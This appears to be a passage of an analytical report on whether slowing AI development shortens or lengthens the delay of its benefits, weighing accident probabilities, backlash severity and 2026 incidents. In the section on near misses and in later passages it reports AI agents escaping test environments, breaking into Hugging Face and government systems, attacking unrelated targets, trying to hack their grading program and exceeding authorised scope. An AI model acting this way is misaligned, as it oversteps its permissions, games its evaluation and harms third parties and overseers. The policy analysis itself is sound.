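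The two conversions may differ. A queue absorbs a limited amount of time, which may be most of a short delay but only a small part of a long one. If a queue absorbs the first six months of any delay, the expected delay in the example falls from 2.4 years to 2.25 on the fast path, and from 2.2 years to 1.7 on the cautious path. Caution's advantage grows from ten weeks to more than six months. This holds only if the queue remains after an accident, and a regulator frightened by the accident might also approve fewer drugs.

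### How certain the delay is

A slowdown that starts as a one-year delay could end up longer or shorter. People who argue for speed often treat the delay from caution as certain and the accident as speculative. The worked example was similar, since it assumed a one-year delay in every cautious scenario.

Caution could cause a longer delay if a temporary measure is extended. Anthropic, which put off training its next model by at least six weeks, has said it will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security falls short by January, according to Sambad English. The draft treaty has no fixed end date. It might require, for example, a years-long record of solving alignment problems (problems in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) before governments lifted the restrictions. Scher and colleagues think that five years might not be enough.

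Rules can also outlast the reasons for them. Grace gives the example of a US Food and Drug Administration ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. The bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Restrictions on early recombinant DNA research, which combined genetic material from different organisms, were milder. Researchers organised a moratorium on their own work, then replaced it with guidelines that still prohibited certain experiments. Grace was looking for valuable technologies that people had held back, so her list shows that restrictions can last for decades but not how often a short pause turns into a long one.

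Money and competition tend to shorten the delay. Amodei told Collison that many trillions of dollars of capital stood in the way of even a slight slowdown, and he told Patel that regulators in rich countries find it hard to stop a product that is clearly the best available and can make a lot of money. Rivals can also cut a pause short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

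A company may also announce a slowdown but barely slow down. The New Indian Express objects that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Even a real pause is hard to measure, because the delay depends on when the work would otherwise have started. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post about Anthropic's postponement, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date. The company kept releasing products in the same months, so its customers may have noticed no delay.

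Caution would also cause less delay if it led to more reliable products that people adopted sooner. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up this hope as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." Amodei's remarks to Patel give it some indirect support. He said that large companies adopt Anthropic's coding tool many months later than start-ups do, partly because it has to pass legal, security and compliance checks. He also said that AI has to become more reliable at operating a computer before it can take over some jobs. A developer that spent a slowdown on these problems might recover part of the lost time.

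But Amodei also described companies that skip their usual purchasing procedures because the tool is so productive, which suggests that greater capability can speed up adoption too. And a bank's lawyers may take just as long to review a safer model. The evidence that a pause can overrun is more direct than the evidence that it would speed up adoption. So without better information, an analyst should probably set d somewhat above the pause's announced length before subtracting anything for catch-up or queues.

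Even a small chance of a long extension can change which option has the shorter expected delay. Suppose that a one-year slowdown has a 5% chance of lasting five years longer even without an accident. (An extension that followed an accident would count toward the setback length.) The expected caution delay, d, rises to 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.25 years, which is just above the break-even value of 1.2, so speed now has the shorter expected delay. If more reliable products also reached people three months sooner, d would return to one year and caution would again have the shorter expected delay.

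## Estimating how far caution lowers the chance of an accident

The worked example assumed that a year of caution would lower the accident probability from 0.50 to 0.25. Nothing in the report so far supports either number, and the result depends on the difference between them.

How much caution lowers the chance of an accident matters more than how high that chance is. Suppose a pessimist puts the accident probability at 90% on the fast path and 85% on the cautious one, while an optimist puts it at 20% and 5%. With q = 0.6 and L = 8 as before, caution prevents an expected 0.24 years of setback by the pessimist's estimates and 0.72 years by the optimist's. The pessimist is more worried about accidents but has only a third as much reason to accept a delay to avoid them. Someone who thinks a serious accident is inevitable, however careful companies are, has no reason to slow down to avoid that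 setback.

An analyst can first estimate the probability of an accident on the fast path, for which past incidents and forecasts give some guidance, and then estimate how far caution would lower it. The reduction depends on how accidents happen and who causes them.

### What counts as an accident

Many predictions are too vague to check. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a remedy from Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasts. The forecaster ties the prediction to an objective measure, sets a deadline and waits. A forecast of AI accidents also needs a rule for deciding when AI is to blame.

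One forecasting market, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, has all three. The incident must cause $1 billion of damage by the end of a stated year, counting each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths are enough. It must also follow directly from an AI's decisions, actions or output and be something that would not have happened without the AI.

A backlash depends on whether the public blames AI, which is a looser test than the market's rule. In a recent attack on South Korean financial organisations, a hacker allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Anthropic's coding tool where to sell it. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, gives the attack as an example of the damage one person can do. Digital Trends, summarizing the same article, attributed it to "rogue AI agents".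 The market's rule might exclude the attack because a person chose the targets, but readers of the Digital Trends summary would blame AI. The estimate should include accidents that the public blames on AI, even if the market's rule excludes them.

The analyst partly chooses how much harm counts as an accident. A billion-dollar accident is more likely than a hundred-billion-dollar one but less likely to cause a backlash, so a lower threshold raises a and lowers q. Either threshold works if a and q both use it. An analyst who combined the probability of a billion-dollar loss with the public reaction to Chernobyl would greatly overstate the expected setback.

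The time window has to match as well. A forecast for 2030 covers too short a period if the cures come in 2035.

### The near misses of 2026

In July, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed and tried to hack the program grading them, though they did little damage.

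Other cases followed the same pattern. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the live systems of three organisations during tests, and Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry. The Western Journal's *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event'*, a partisan American account that draws on The Atlantic, reports that OpenAI models got into Australian government records in the Medicare database and probed at least three other agencies. It does not report that anyone lost money or medical care.

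None of these incidents caused close to a billion dollars of damage, so by the market's standard there have still been no serious accidents. But a single year without an accident cannot rule out even a very high accident rate. If accidents happened at random at an average rate of three a year, one year in 20 would still have none.

Engineers can sometimes estimate how often rare accidents will happen by counting near misses and multiplying by the share that become serious. For AI, nobody knows that share. Ten near misses a year would mean one serious accident a decade if one in 100 became serious, but one a year if one in ten did. The count is also uncertain, because it depends partly on what companies disclose. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, indicated in public testimony that Australian officials would probably never have known about the Medicare intrusion if the company had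 not told them. An increase in reported incidents could therefore partly reflect companies being more honest about them.

The near misses are more useful as evidence about causes. At OpenAI and Anthropic, new or powerful models got out of tests that their developers had set up badly. With more time, developers could build better barriers before running such tests, so caution ought to prevent this kind of accident. But the hacker in the South Korean attack used models that were already available, so slowing the training of new ones would not have stopped him.

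### What insiders expect

Many AI industry insiders told Axios in October 2026 that they expected a major event within six to twelve months, according to Ya Libnan's repost. Executives were planning for a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. In September, Amodei had warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. ČT24's *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“*, a Czech report on the industry's fears, describes a 12 October article in which Anthropic warned that AI able to spread copies of itself across the internet without being stopped was only months away.

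These insiders have seen unreleased models and internal test results, so their alarm is some evidence of risk, but it is not a calibrated probability. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and others can check this only if she makes many precise forecasts. The Axios account does not give the number of insiders, the odds they would accept or the amount of damage that makes an event "major". Amodei's warning is about what a swarm could be capable of if it behaved as badly as the one in July. A capable swarm might never attack, or defenders might stop it.

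Other people in the industry disagree. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company did not treat its scenarios as inevitable. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, calling Amodei's idea "far-fetched".

Even if the insiders are right, their forecast only weakly supports the claim that a slowdown would reduce total delay. An accident in the next few months would probably involve a model that developers have already trained. It would be likely on both paths, so it would add little to the difference between a_f and a_c.

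### Forecasts with definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute publishes some of the most carefully defined estimates. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. In September 2026, the median was a 0.01% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within twelve months, and a 0.47% chance that it would do so by the end of 2030. The institute's human experts gave 0.3% by 2030.

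Those figures are for catastrophes, which the comparison of delays leaves out. But the dashboard also covers smaller losses, which Harford points out people can observe and learn from. Forecasts of these losses also avoid the common criticism that no validated method lies behind estimates of human extinction from AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes that criticism but doesn't extend it to forecasting in general. An accident that costs a billion dollars may still be hard to predict, but forecasters will find out whether they were right.

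The 272 experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave much higher numbers. They judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new precautions. If 18 such risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85%. They surely overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but it is still far above 0.47%. Much of the gap comes from how catastrophe is defined. The MIT survey would count $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms, and neither requires the death of a tenth of humanity.

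The billion-dollar market fits the comparison best. In July 2025 its traders put the chance of such an incident at 34% by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030. If 2026 ends without one, those prices imply a chance of (71 − 34) ÷ (100 − 34), or 56%, over the next four years. But they also imply a chance of 4% in 2029 and 36% in 2030, if none has happened by the start of that year, and there is no obvious reason for such a jump. The prices also predate the 2026 incidents. They only make an a_f of about one half plausible, so an analyst should also try values well above and below it.

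### Forecasting the difference

To estimate what caution would achieve, forecasters have to answer the same question for both fast and slow development, rather than forecast a_f alone. The MIT survey did something similar. According to MIT FutureTech, its experts considered business as usual and a scenario in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce risk. Using the same experts for both helps because someone who is generally too pessimistic will be too pessimistic in both answers, so subtracting one answer from the other cancels some of the error. However, the survey asked about precautions rather than a slowdown, which is only one way to enable them.

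Conditional forecasts of this kind, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens, are harder to trust. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

A conditional forecast may also fail to measure the effect of slowing down. Companies are more likely to slow down after a frightening near miss, so if they do slow down, their models may have been unusually dangerous all along. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict more accidents if companies slow down, even if the slowdown prevents many others. The comparison requires a causal estimate of what would happen if the same companies, with the same models, chose to slow down.

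The Forecasting Research Institute found that its AI forecasters considered an AI catastrophe by 2030 more likely if AI progressed faster. Their probability estimates rose by a factor of 1.42 across the group when each forecaster assumed that AI capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast.

Suppose that caution divided the accident hazard by a factor of the same size, 1.42. A probability of 0.50 corresponds to an accumulated hazard H of 0.69, because 1 − e^(−0.69) = 0.50. Dividing 0.69 by 1.42 gives 0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−0.49) = 0.39. With the example's other values, lowering the probability by 0.11 would prevent about 0.55 years of setback, too little to justify a one-year delay. This calculation is only illustrative, because the original factor was for catastrophes and nobody has worked out how long a slowdown would have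 to be to make that much difference to capabilities.

### A model of waiting

Gan's model of pacing is a way to think about the causes directly. It covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. In the model, a company divides its growing computing power among customers, research to make its AI stronger, and safety research.

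The model includes both state hazard, which builds up every month that a model is in use, and step hazard, which comes with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. The exposure, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period. Gan borrows an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which 18 months of development at full speed have a 75% probability of causing a catastrophe. The corresponding H is 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75.

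Suppose first that safety research achieves nothing. A company that slows down still takes all the same steps, so its total step hazard is unchanged, but it keeps each model in use for longer. If its computing power stays fixed, a pause makes catastrophe more likely because it adds the state hazard of the current model for as long as the pause lasts.

Growing computing power can reverse this. In Gan's scenario it doubles every six months, so after a pause the company catches up partway and passes more quickly through the later, more dangerous levels. A 12-month pause at the start adds 12 × 0.00235, or 0.0282, to the exposure while the company waits, and removes 0.201 afterwards. H falls from 1.386 to 1.213, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. The reduction is about the same whenever the pause begins, but a later pause adds more exposure during the wait because the current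 model is more dangerous by then. The added exposure equals the reduction for a pause that starts at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the risk.

A pause does far more good if the company learns from it. If the company puts the computing power freed by the same 12-month pause into safety research, then resumes at its old pace, the probability of catastrophe falls to 15%. Gan also derives a test for whether one more month of waiting lowers the risk, assuming the company would then continue exactly as before:

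safety knowledge gained in the month × exposure still ahead > state hazard of the current model

At the start, with the usual amount of safety research, the left side is 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119, and the right side is 0.002. By month 15.9 the two sides are equal, because most of the danger that new knowledge could have reduced has already passed and the current model has become dangerous.

The weak point is the figure of 0.086, which means that a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has measured it. Gan chose it to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project about how much regulation could achieve. If the true value is zero, the proposal to guarantee minimum shares of computing power to customers and safety research would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and the proposal to make AI researchers work with a 21-month-old model would raise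 it by 16.8 points.

An analyst should not use these probabilities to compare delays, because Gan's catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, after which a backlash could not delay AI development. Using them would give a_f = 0.75 and a_c = 0.15, and caution would seem to prevent 2.9 years of setback.

Accidents may also come earlier than Gan assumes. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when the models are strongest, but a serious cyberattack could come much sooner, from the kind of model people already use. If the model in use at the start were about seven times as dangerous as Gan assumes, and later models were no more dangerous than Gan assumes, a 12-month pause in which people learned nothing would add as much exposure as it removed. An early pause would then lower the risk only through what people learned during it.

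### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, people learn about a technology both by waiting and as a firm expands it, but the firm cannot reverse an expansion. Waiting has value because bad news may arrive while the technology is still small. Their case for an adjustable speed cap holds even if the firm knows more than the regulator, and even if the firm gains more than society when things go well or suffers less when they go badly.

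Time can also make a technology safer without anyone learning more about it. In an extension of the model, a harmful technology can become safe as people develop remedies or institutions adapt, though this happens more slowly when the technology is already large. Altman similarly says that companies may have to pace development so that society has time to "harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). For example, a bank that spends an extra year repairing its software will be harder to rob, even if AI researchers learn nothing in that time.

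The main objection is that people often learn to make a technology safe by using it and seeing what goes wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* cites a former OpenAI safety employee who blames the current risks on a lack of safety culture, which the aviation and nuclear industries learned through experience. If AI companies have to learn it the same way, a slowdown could just postpone the lessons. The Hugging Face attack supports this view to some extent. It showed how a swarm of agents could behave while doing very little harm, and waiting in 2023 would not have produced that evidence.

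Amodei agrees with much of this, which is why he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. So the objection may be a reason to slow down later rather than never. In Gan's model, if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of any early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start to month 9.2. But the later pause is only slightly better, lowering the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate one.

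The objection is stronger against restrictions on releasing models than against a slower pace of training. Under a training slowdown, hundreds of millions of people could keep using existing models, and developers could keep learning from the results. Learning from accidents also risks delay. Near misses cause almost none, but with q = 0.6 and L = 8, each serious accident causes an expected delay of 4.8 years. The case for learning from accidents therefore depends on accidents that are serious enough to teach the industry something but too small to turn the public against it.

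### Accidents that others cause

Caution by some developers does not bind the rest. According to Ya Libnan's repost, the companies' planners worry that people can already download too many open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. A company can withdraw its own service if it misbehaves, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open model. The repost also says that most cybersecurity professionals see AI as the only defence against rogue AI. If they are right, a slowdown that kept better defensive tools from banks and power companies could increase the risk from attackers who ignored the slowdown.

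Caution can do less to lower the chance of an accident when more of the hazard comes from people who do not slow down. The illustrative figures below use a_f = 0.50, q = 0.6 and L = 8, and ignore the added exposure from a longer path.

| Share of the hazard from people who do not slow down | Setback prevented if caution halves everyone else's hazard | Setback prevented if caution removes everyone else's hazard |
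|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 years | 2.40 years |
| A quarter | 0.71 years | 1.64 years |
| Half | 0.45 years | 0.99 years |
| Three quarters | 0.22 years | 0.45 years |

If half of the hazard comes from people who do not slow down, a one-year slowdown prevents less delay than it causes, even if it makes every participating developer perfectly safe. A one-year slowdown also prevents slightly less delay than it causes if everybody takes part but caution only halves their hazard. In the original example, the slowdown prevented 1.2 years of delay because it halved the probability of an accident from 0.50 to 0.25. Halving the hazard lowers the probability only to 0.29.

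Nobody has a good estimate of the share. It may be smaller than the number of open models suggests, because less advanced developers learn from the leaders. In Gan's model of two competing countries, the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. A halt by the leader therefore slows the follower too, and the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. The scenario is illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible and would also apply to makers of open models who borrow from the leading companies. The largest accidents may also require the strongest models, which few companies can build.

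How much caution lowers the chance of an accident also depends on the kind of accident. A slowdown among the leading companies could prevent most escapes from their own laboratories but would hardly affect a thief who has already downloaded a model. An analyst who expects the next serious accident to resemble the Hugging Face attack should therefore estimate a much larger benefit from caution than one who expects it to resemble the South Korean bank thefts.

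## Estimating how severe the backlash would be

An accident delays AI's benefits only if people respond by slowing the technology, and the delay depends on how much they slow it and for how long. The worked example assumed a 0.6 chance that an accident triggers a setback (q) and a setback length of eight years (L). With the example's other values, a year of caution breaks even when q × L equals four years, so an analyst mainly needs to know whether the true value is well above or well below four.

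### Depth, duration and breadth

A backlash seldom stops a technology completely. Its *depth* is the share of normal progress that it removes, and its *duration* is the number of years it lasts. The setback length is

L = depth × duration − catch-up

Suppose a severe backlash removes 90% of normal progress for ten years and developers later recover one year. Then L is 0.9 × 10 − 1, or 8 years. Suppose instead that a mild backlash removes 60% for two years and developers recover 0.2 years. Then L is 0.6 × 2 − 0.2, or 1 year. In the worked example, caution prevents an expected 1.2 years of delay if every backlash is severe, but only 0.15 years, about eight weeks, if every backlash is mild.

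The depth of a backlash can also change as fear fades. If a backlash removes 90% of progress for three years, 50% for the next four and 20% for the last three, the loss before catch-up is 2.7 + 2 + 0.6 = 5.3 years. Applying the initial 90% to the whole decade would give nine years.

*Breadth* is the share of the benefits that a backlash delays. If half of AI's medical value came from existing models, an eight-year setback that affected only new models would count as four years of full delay. The delay from caution should be weighted the same way, so breadth changes the comparison only when the backlash and the slowdown would delay different things.

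### From an accident to a slowdown

To estimate q, an analyst can follow the steps from an accident to a slowdown. People have to blame AI and stay interested long enough to create a strong demand for restrictions. Then something has to slow AI development: a new law, lawsuits, insurers who refuse cover, investors who withdraw, or customers who stop using the technology.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that people blame AI and, if they do, an 80% chance that the demand for restrictions becomes strong. Suppose each of the five brakes then has a 20% chance of slowing AI. If the brakes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67, and q is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.67 = 0.48. If they always work or fail together, q is only 0.14. The true value is probably in between, because a frightened public influences juries and investors as well as legislators. An estimate based only on whether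 Congress would pass a law leaves out the other four brakes.

AI is easier to blame when a company admits that its system did the damage, as OpenAI did in July, than when AI plays one part in a larger decision. Futurism's *Blast Radius* describes an American strike that killed more than 160 people, dozens of them children, at an Iranian elementary school. The Pentagon reportedly uses Anthropic's Claude to select targets in that war, but the military has refused to say whether AI helped plan the strike. Without a known connection to AI, the deaths are unlikely to turn the public against it.

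Blame can also come too late to cause much backlash. A commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a LessWrong post about the aftermath of an AI disaster, imagines a nuclear warhead exploding in a city and experts arguing over whether an AI, human hackers or terrorists were responsible. A year later, the case against AI is fairly convincing, but the explosion is no longer news.

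How long people pay attention depends on more than the number of deaths. Another commenter suggests that people react most strongly when victims are young and die suddenly in a way that could happen to anyone, which would explain why the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused more emotion than COVID. Chance also plays a part. Trevor Klee, in an essay for a forecasting prize, notes that *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, opened in March 1979, the same month as the accident at Three Mile Island. That September, 200,000 people protested against nuclear power in New York.

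Much of the demand for restrictions on AI already exists. Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* cites a June survey by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 63% of Americans said they would rather ban AI than leave it unregulated. Nearly 80% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, so the 63% would not necessarily choose a ban if standards were an option. The results suggest that a politician who proposed strict rules after an accident would already have the support of most voters.

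Even without new legislation, uncertainty alone can slow AI development. In one of Klee's scenarios, an AI-generated political commentator incites a deadly riot, and victims sue both its creators and the company whose language model it used. Development slows while everyone tries to work out what they could be liable for. An insurer facing the same uncertainty might exclude damage by AI from its policies, which would hurt a small hospital more than a company worth a trillion dollars. Investors can hold back too. Klee thinks that after Three Mile Island few would have risked money on a new type of reactor that regulators might never approve.

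### What followed the 2026 incidents

The clearest effects of the attack on Hugging Face were pauses that AI companies imposed on themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold then, although smaller training runs continued. The hold had probably ended by 28 August, when, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model.

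Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and suspended outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. Most of the training had resumed by the start of September, although Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says some high-risk training environments still needed manual review.

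OpenAI halted training again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). The halt lasted 11 days (ANI, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), and training resumed on 1 October after OpenAI barred internet access during training (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

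Even if all progress had stopped during OpenAI's two training pauses, the delay would have been only 25 days in total. The permanent precautions could cause a longer delay. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the company monitored everything and its progress depended only on the remaining computing power, it would lose about a sixth of its normal progress, or two months every year. The real delay is probably much smaller, because the monitoring covers only some of the work.

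Voluntary pauses like these are not strictly backlash, but they delay the benefits because of an incident, so an analyst should add them to the setback. Anthropic later postponed a training run from November to January, but Amodei said that no safety incident had caused this, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so that postponement belongs with the caution delay.

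The federal government did much less than the companies. In mid-September, after more than 1,300 computer scientists had called for a slowdown, Sanger and Volz found "almost no substantive response" in the capital (*As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*). On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

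A day later, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed an inquiry into the AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, so it may not have been a response to the attack, despite the timing.

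Investors also kept putting money into AI companies. Fortune reports that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest public offering in history, according to UA.News.

Pressure from courts and voters grew in the autumn. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill on advanced AI to require audits of recursive self-improvement. But some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

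On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack. AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. At the start of December, the lawsuit was two weeks old and Trahan's bill was still a draft, so it was too early to tell whether either would slow AI development.

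So far, the 2026 incidents seem to have caused delays of weeks rather than years. They are weak evidence of how severe the backlash to a deadly accident would be, because the July attack injured nobody and its main victim was another AI company, so few voters had a personal reason to be angry. A deadly accident in 2027 would also happen under a different Congress, and the House already has a cross-party AI caucus that plans to advise on the response when AI systems malfunction.

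### Would a disaster halt AI research?

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that governments would react strongly to a disaster caused by a technology company because there would be a culprit. Some people expect a weak response, since COVID killed millions and did little to make governments prepare for the next pandemic, but the post replies that a pandemic is a natural event with nobody obvious to blame. Its main example is Three Mile Island, which was not conclusively shown to have killed anyone but led to rules that made new American reactors uneconomic. If the media could pin millions of deaths on one AI laboratory, the author expects "a near shutdown of AI research".

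Klee thinks a much smaller accident could have a similar effect. He predicts at least one highly publicised mishap before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. He expects the backlash to delay AGI by at least a few decades.

Klee's scenarios are milder than his forecast. In one, a school's automated security system keeps the doors locked during a shooting, and parents win a requirement that humans be able to override every AI. In another, a drug cartel uses AI to design new forms of methamphetamine, and the Drug Enforcement Administration's response adds months of paperwork to routine research. Klee admits that none of his scenarios would end AI development. He thinks people would have to be very frightened, perhaps by the deaths of children, for AI to become as hard to develop as a nuclear plant.

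Both arguments rely heavily on nuclear power, and commenters on the LessWrong post doubt that AI would follow the same course. One notes that the United States could prevent meltdowns on its own soil whatever other countries did. A national ban on AI research would give much less protection, because laboratories could move abroad. Another commenter agrees that a large AI disaster would bring strong regulation, but expects small disasters to be more likely and to have no such effect. This seriously limits the post's use for estimating q. The post describes a disaster that kills millions, and its author doubts that one will happen, because an AI powerful enough to cause it could probably kill everyone. Its confident prediction of a near shutdown is therefore little evidence of how people would respond to a billion-dollar cyberattack.

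The AI companies' planners assume Democrats would move fast to shut down AI after a catastrophe, but they expect obstacles. Ya Libnan's repost of the Axios report lists the economy's dependence on AI, a divided and poorly informed Congress, and the number of models people can already download.

Economic dependence mainly limits how severe a backlash gets and how long it lasts. A commenter on the LessWrong post says that rules limiting growth are easier to pass than new public spending because the loss is less obvious, as it was with reactors that hadn't been built yet. But halting data centre construction would have visible costs within months, and legislators eager to punish an AI company might hesitate to risk a recession.

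Political division makes a new law less likely, which would lower q, but it could also make a law harder to repeal once passed, which would raise L. Politicians also sometimes overcome their divisions in a crisis. A Democratic congressional aide told Axios that the parties cooperated during the 2008 financial crisis and COVID.

Downloadable models make a backlash less broad, since doctors and programmers could keep using the models they have. They do less to protect future progress, because training the most powerful models takes large data centres, which a government can find and shut down.

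The severity of the backlash also depends on the kind of restriction. Digital Trends lists a mandatory kill switch for advanced AI among the proposed responses, and this has more bipartisan support than a pause. Experts doubt that anyone could switch off every AI system, but requiring companies to try would slow research far less than a ban. AI executives are briefing members of Congress now partly to influence which response Congress chooses.

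Rivalry between states also makes a long halt less likely. Trump said after the September incidents that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot, Condon reports. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*.

Klee expects China to restrict AI too. He argues that if Western officials began to worry that AI could become a rival to governments, Chinese officials would see a threat to their own control, and they have sacrificed economic growth for control before. If he is wrong and only the United States stopped, the delay for the world could be fairly short, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is only about six months behind.

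Military competition could make a backlash worse for patients. A commenter on *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides* points out that Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima were all accidents in civilian nuclear power. If AI followed the same pattern, armies would keep developing it while hospitals couldn't use it, so the backlash would delay most of the benefits while leaving much of the danger in place.

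### When a backlash makes a technology safer

Even thousands of deaths need not cause a large setback. Britain abolished its speed limits for cars in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists, although barely a tenth of households owned a car. After campaigning by groups such as the Pedestrians' Association, the government introduced a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas in 1935. This time the police enforced the limit, using unmarked cars, and issued more than 75,000 speeding fines in the first full calendar year. Road deaths fell by more than a tenth in the first year. Over the following decades, better roads, cars, driver training and medical care brought them below 2,000 a year.

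The campaigners got their restrictions, but people did not give up cars, so the setback was close to zero. If this case counts as a backlash when estimating q, its near-zero setback should also count when estimating L. Combining the high q from motoring with the long L from nuclear power would produce a much larger expected delay than either case supports.

Drivers were lucky that a simple remedy, speed limits, dealt with an obvious cause of death. People could also blame the driver in each crash instead of the car. Some AI accidents may have simple remedies too, since OpenAI was able to bar internet access and resume training after 11 days. But if an AI system killed people and engineers could not explain why, nobody would know which restriction would prevent more deaths, and a general ban would be much easier to defend.

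Because the possible reactions differ so much, an analyst should estimate a range of setbacks and average them. Suppose that 40% of serious accidents lead to no slowdown, 40% to the mild one-year setback and 20% to the severe eight-year one. Each serious accident then causes an expected delay of 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2 years. With the trigger chance still at 0.6, this is half the four years that a year of caution needs to break even. Severe backlashes would have to follow about 49% of serious accidents to reach four years. Three Mile Island shows that such a backlash can happen, but neither it nor the events of 2026 give much reason to expect one after half of serious accidents.

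### Should opponents of AI welcome haste?

*PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides* jokingly argues that people who want AI delayed have a reason to welcome haste, because an accident could delay AI for longer than caution would. It adds that ordinary safety work may prevent minor disasters while development continues towards a fatal one.

In the original example, the expected delay is 2.4 years on the fast path and 2.2 years on the cautious one, so someone who wanted only the longest expected delay would choose the fast path. That choice would be a gamble, because in 70 of the 100 imaginary worlds on the fast path there is no backlash and AI arrives without delay. On the cautious path, AI is delayed by at least a year in every world.

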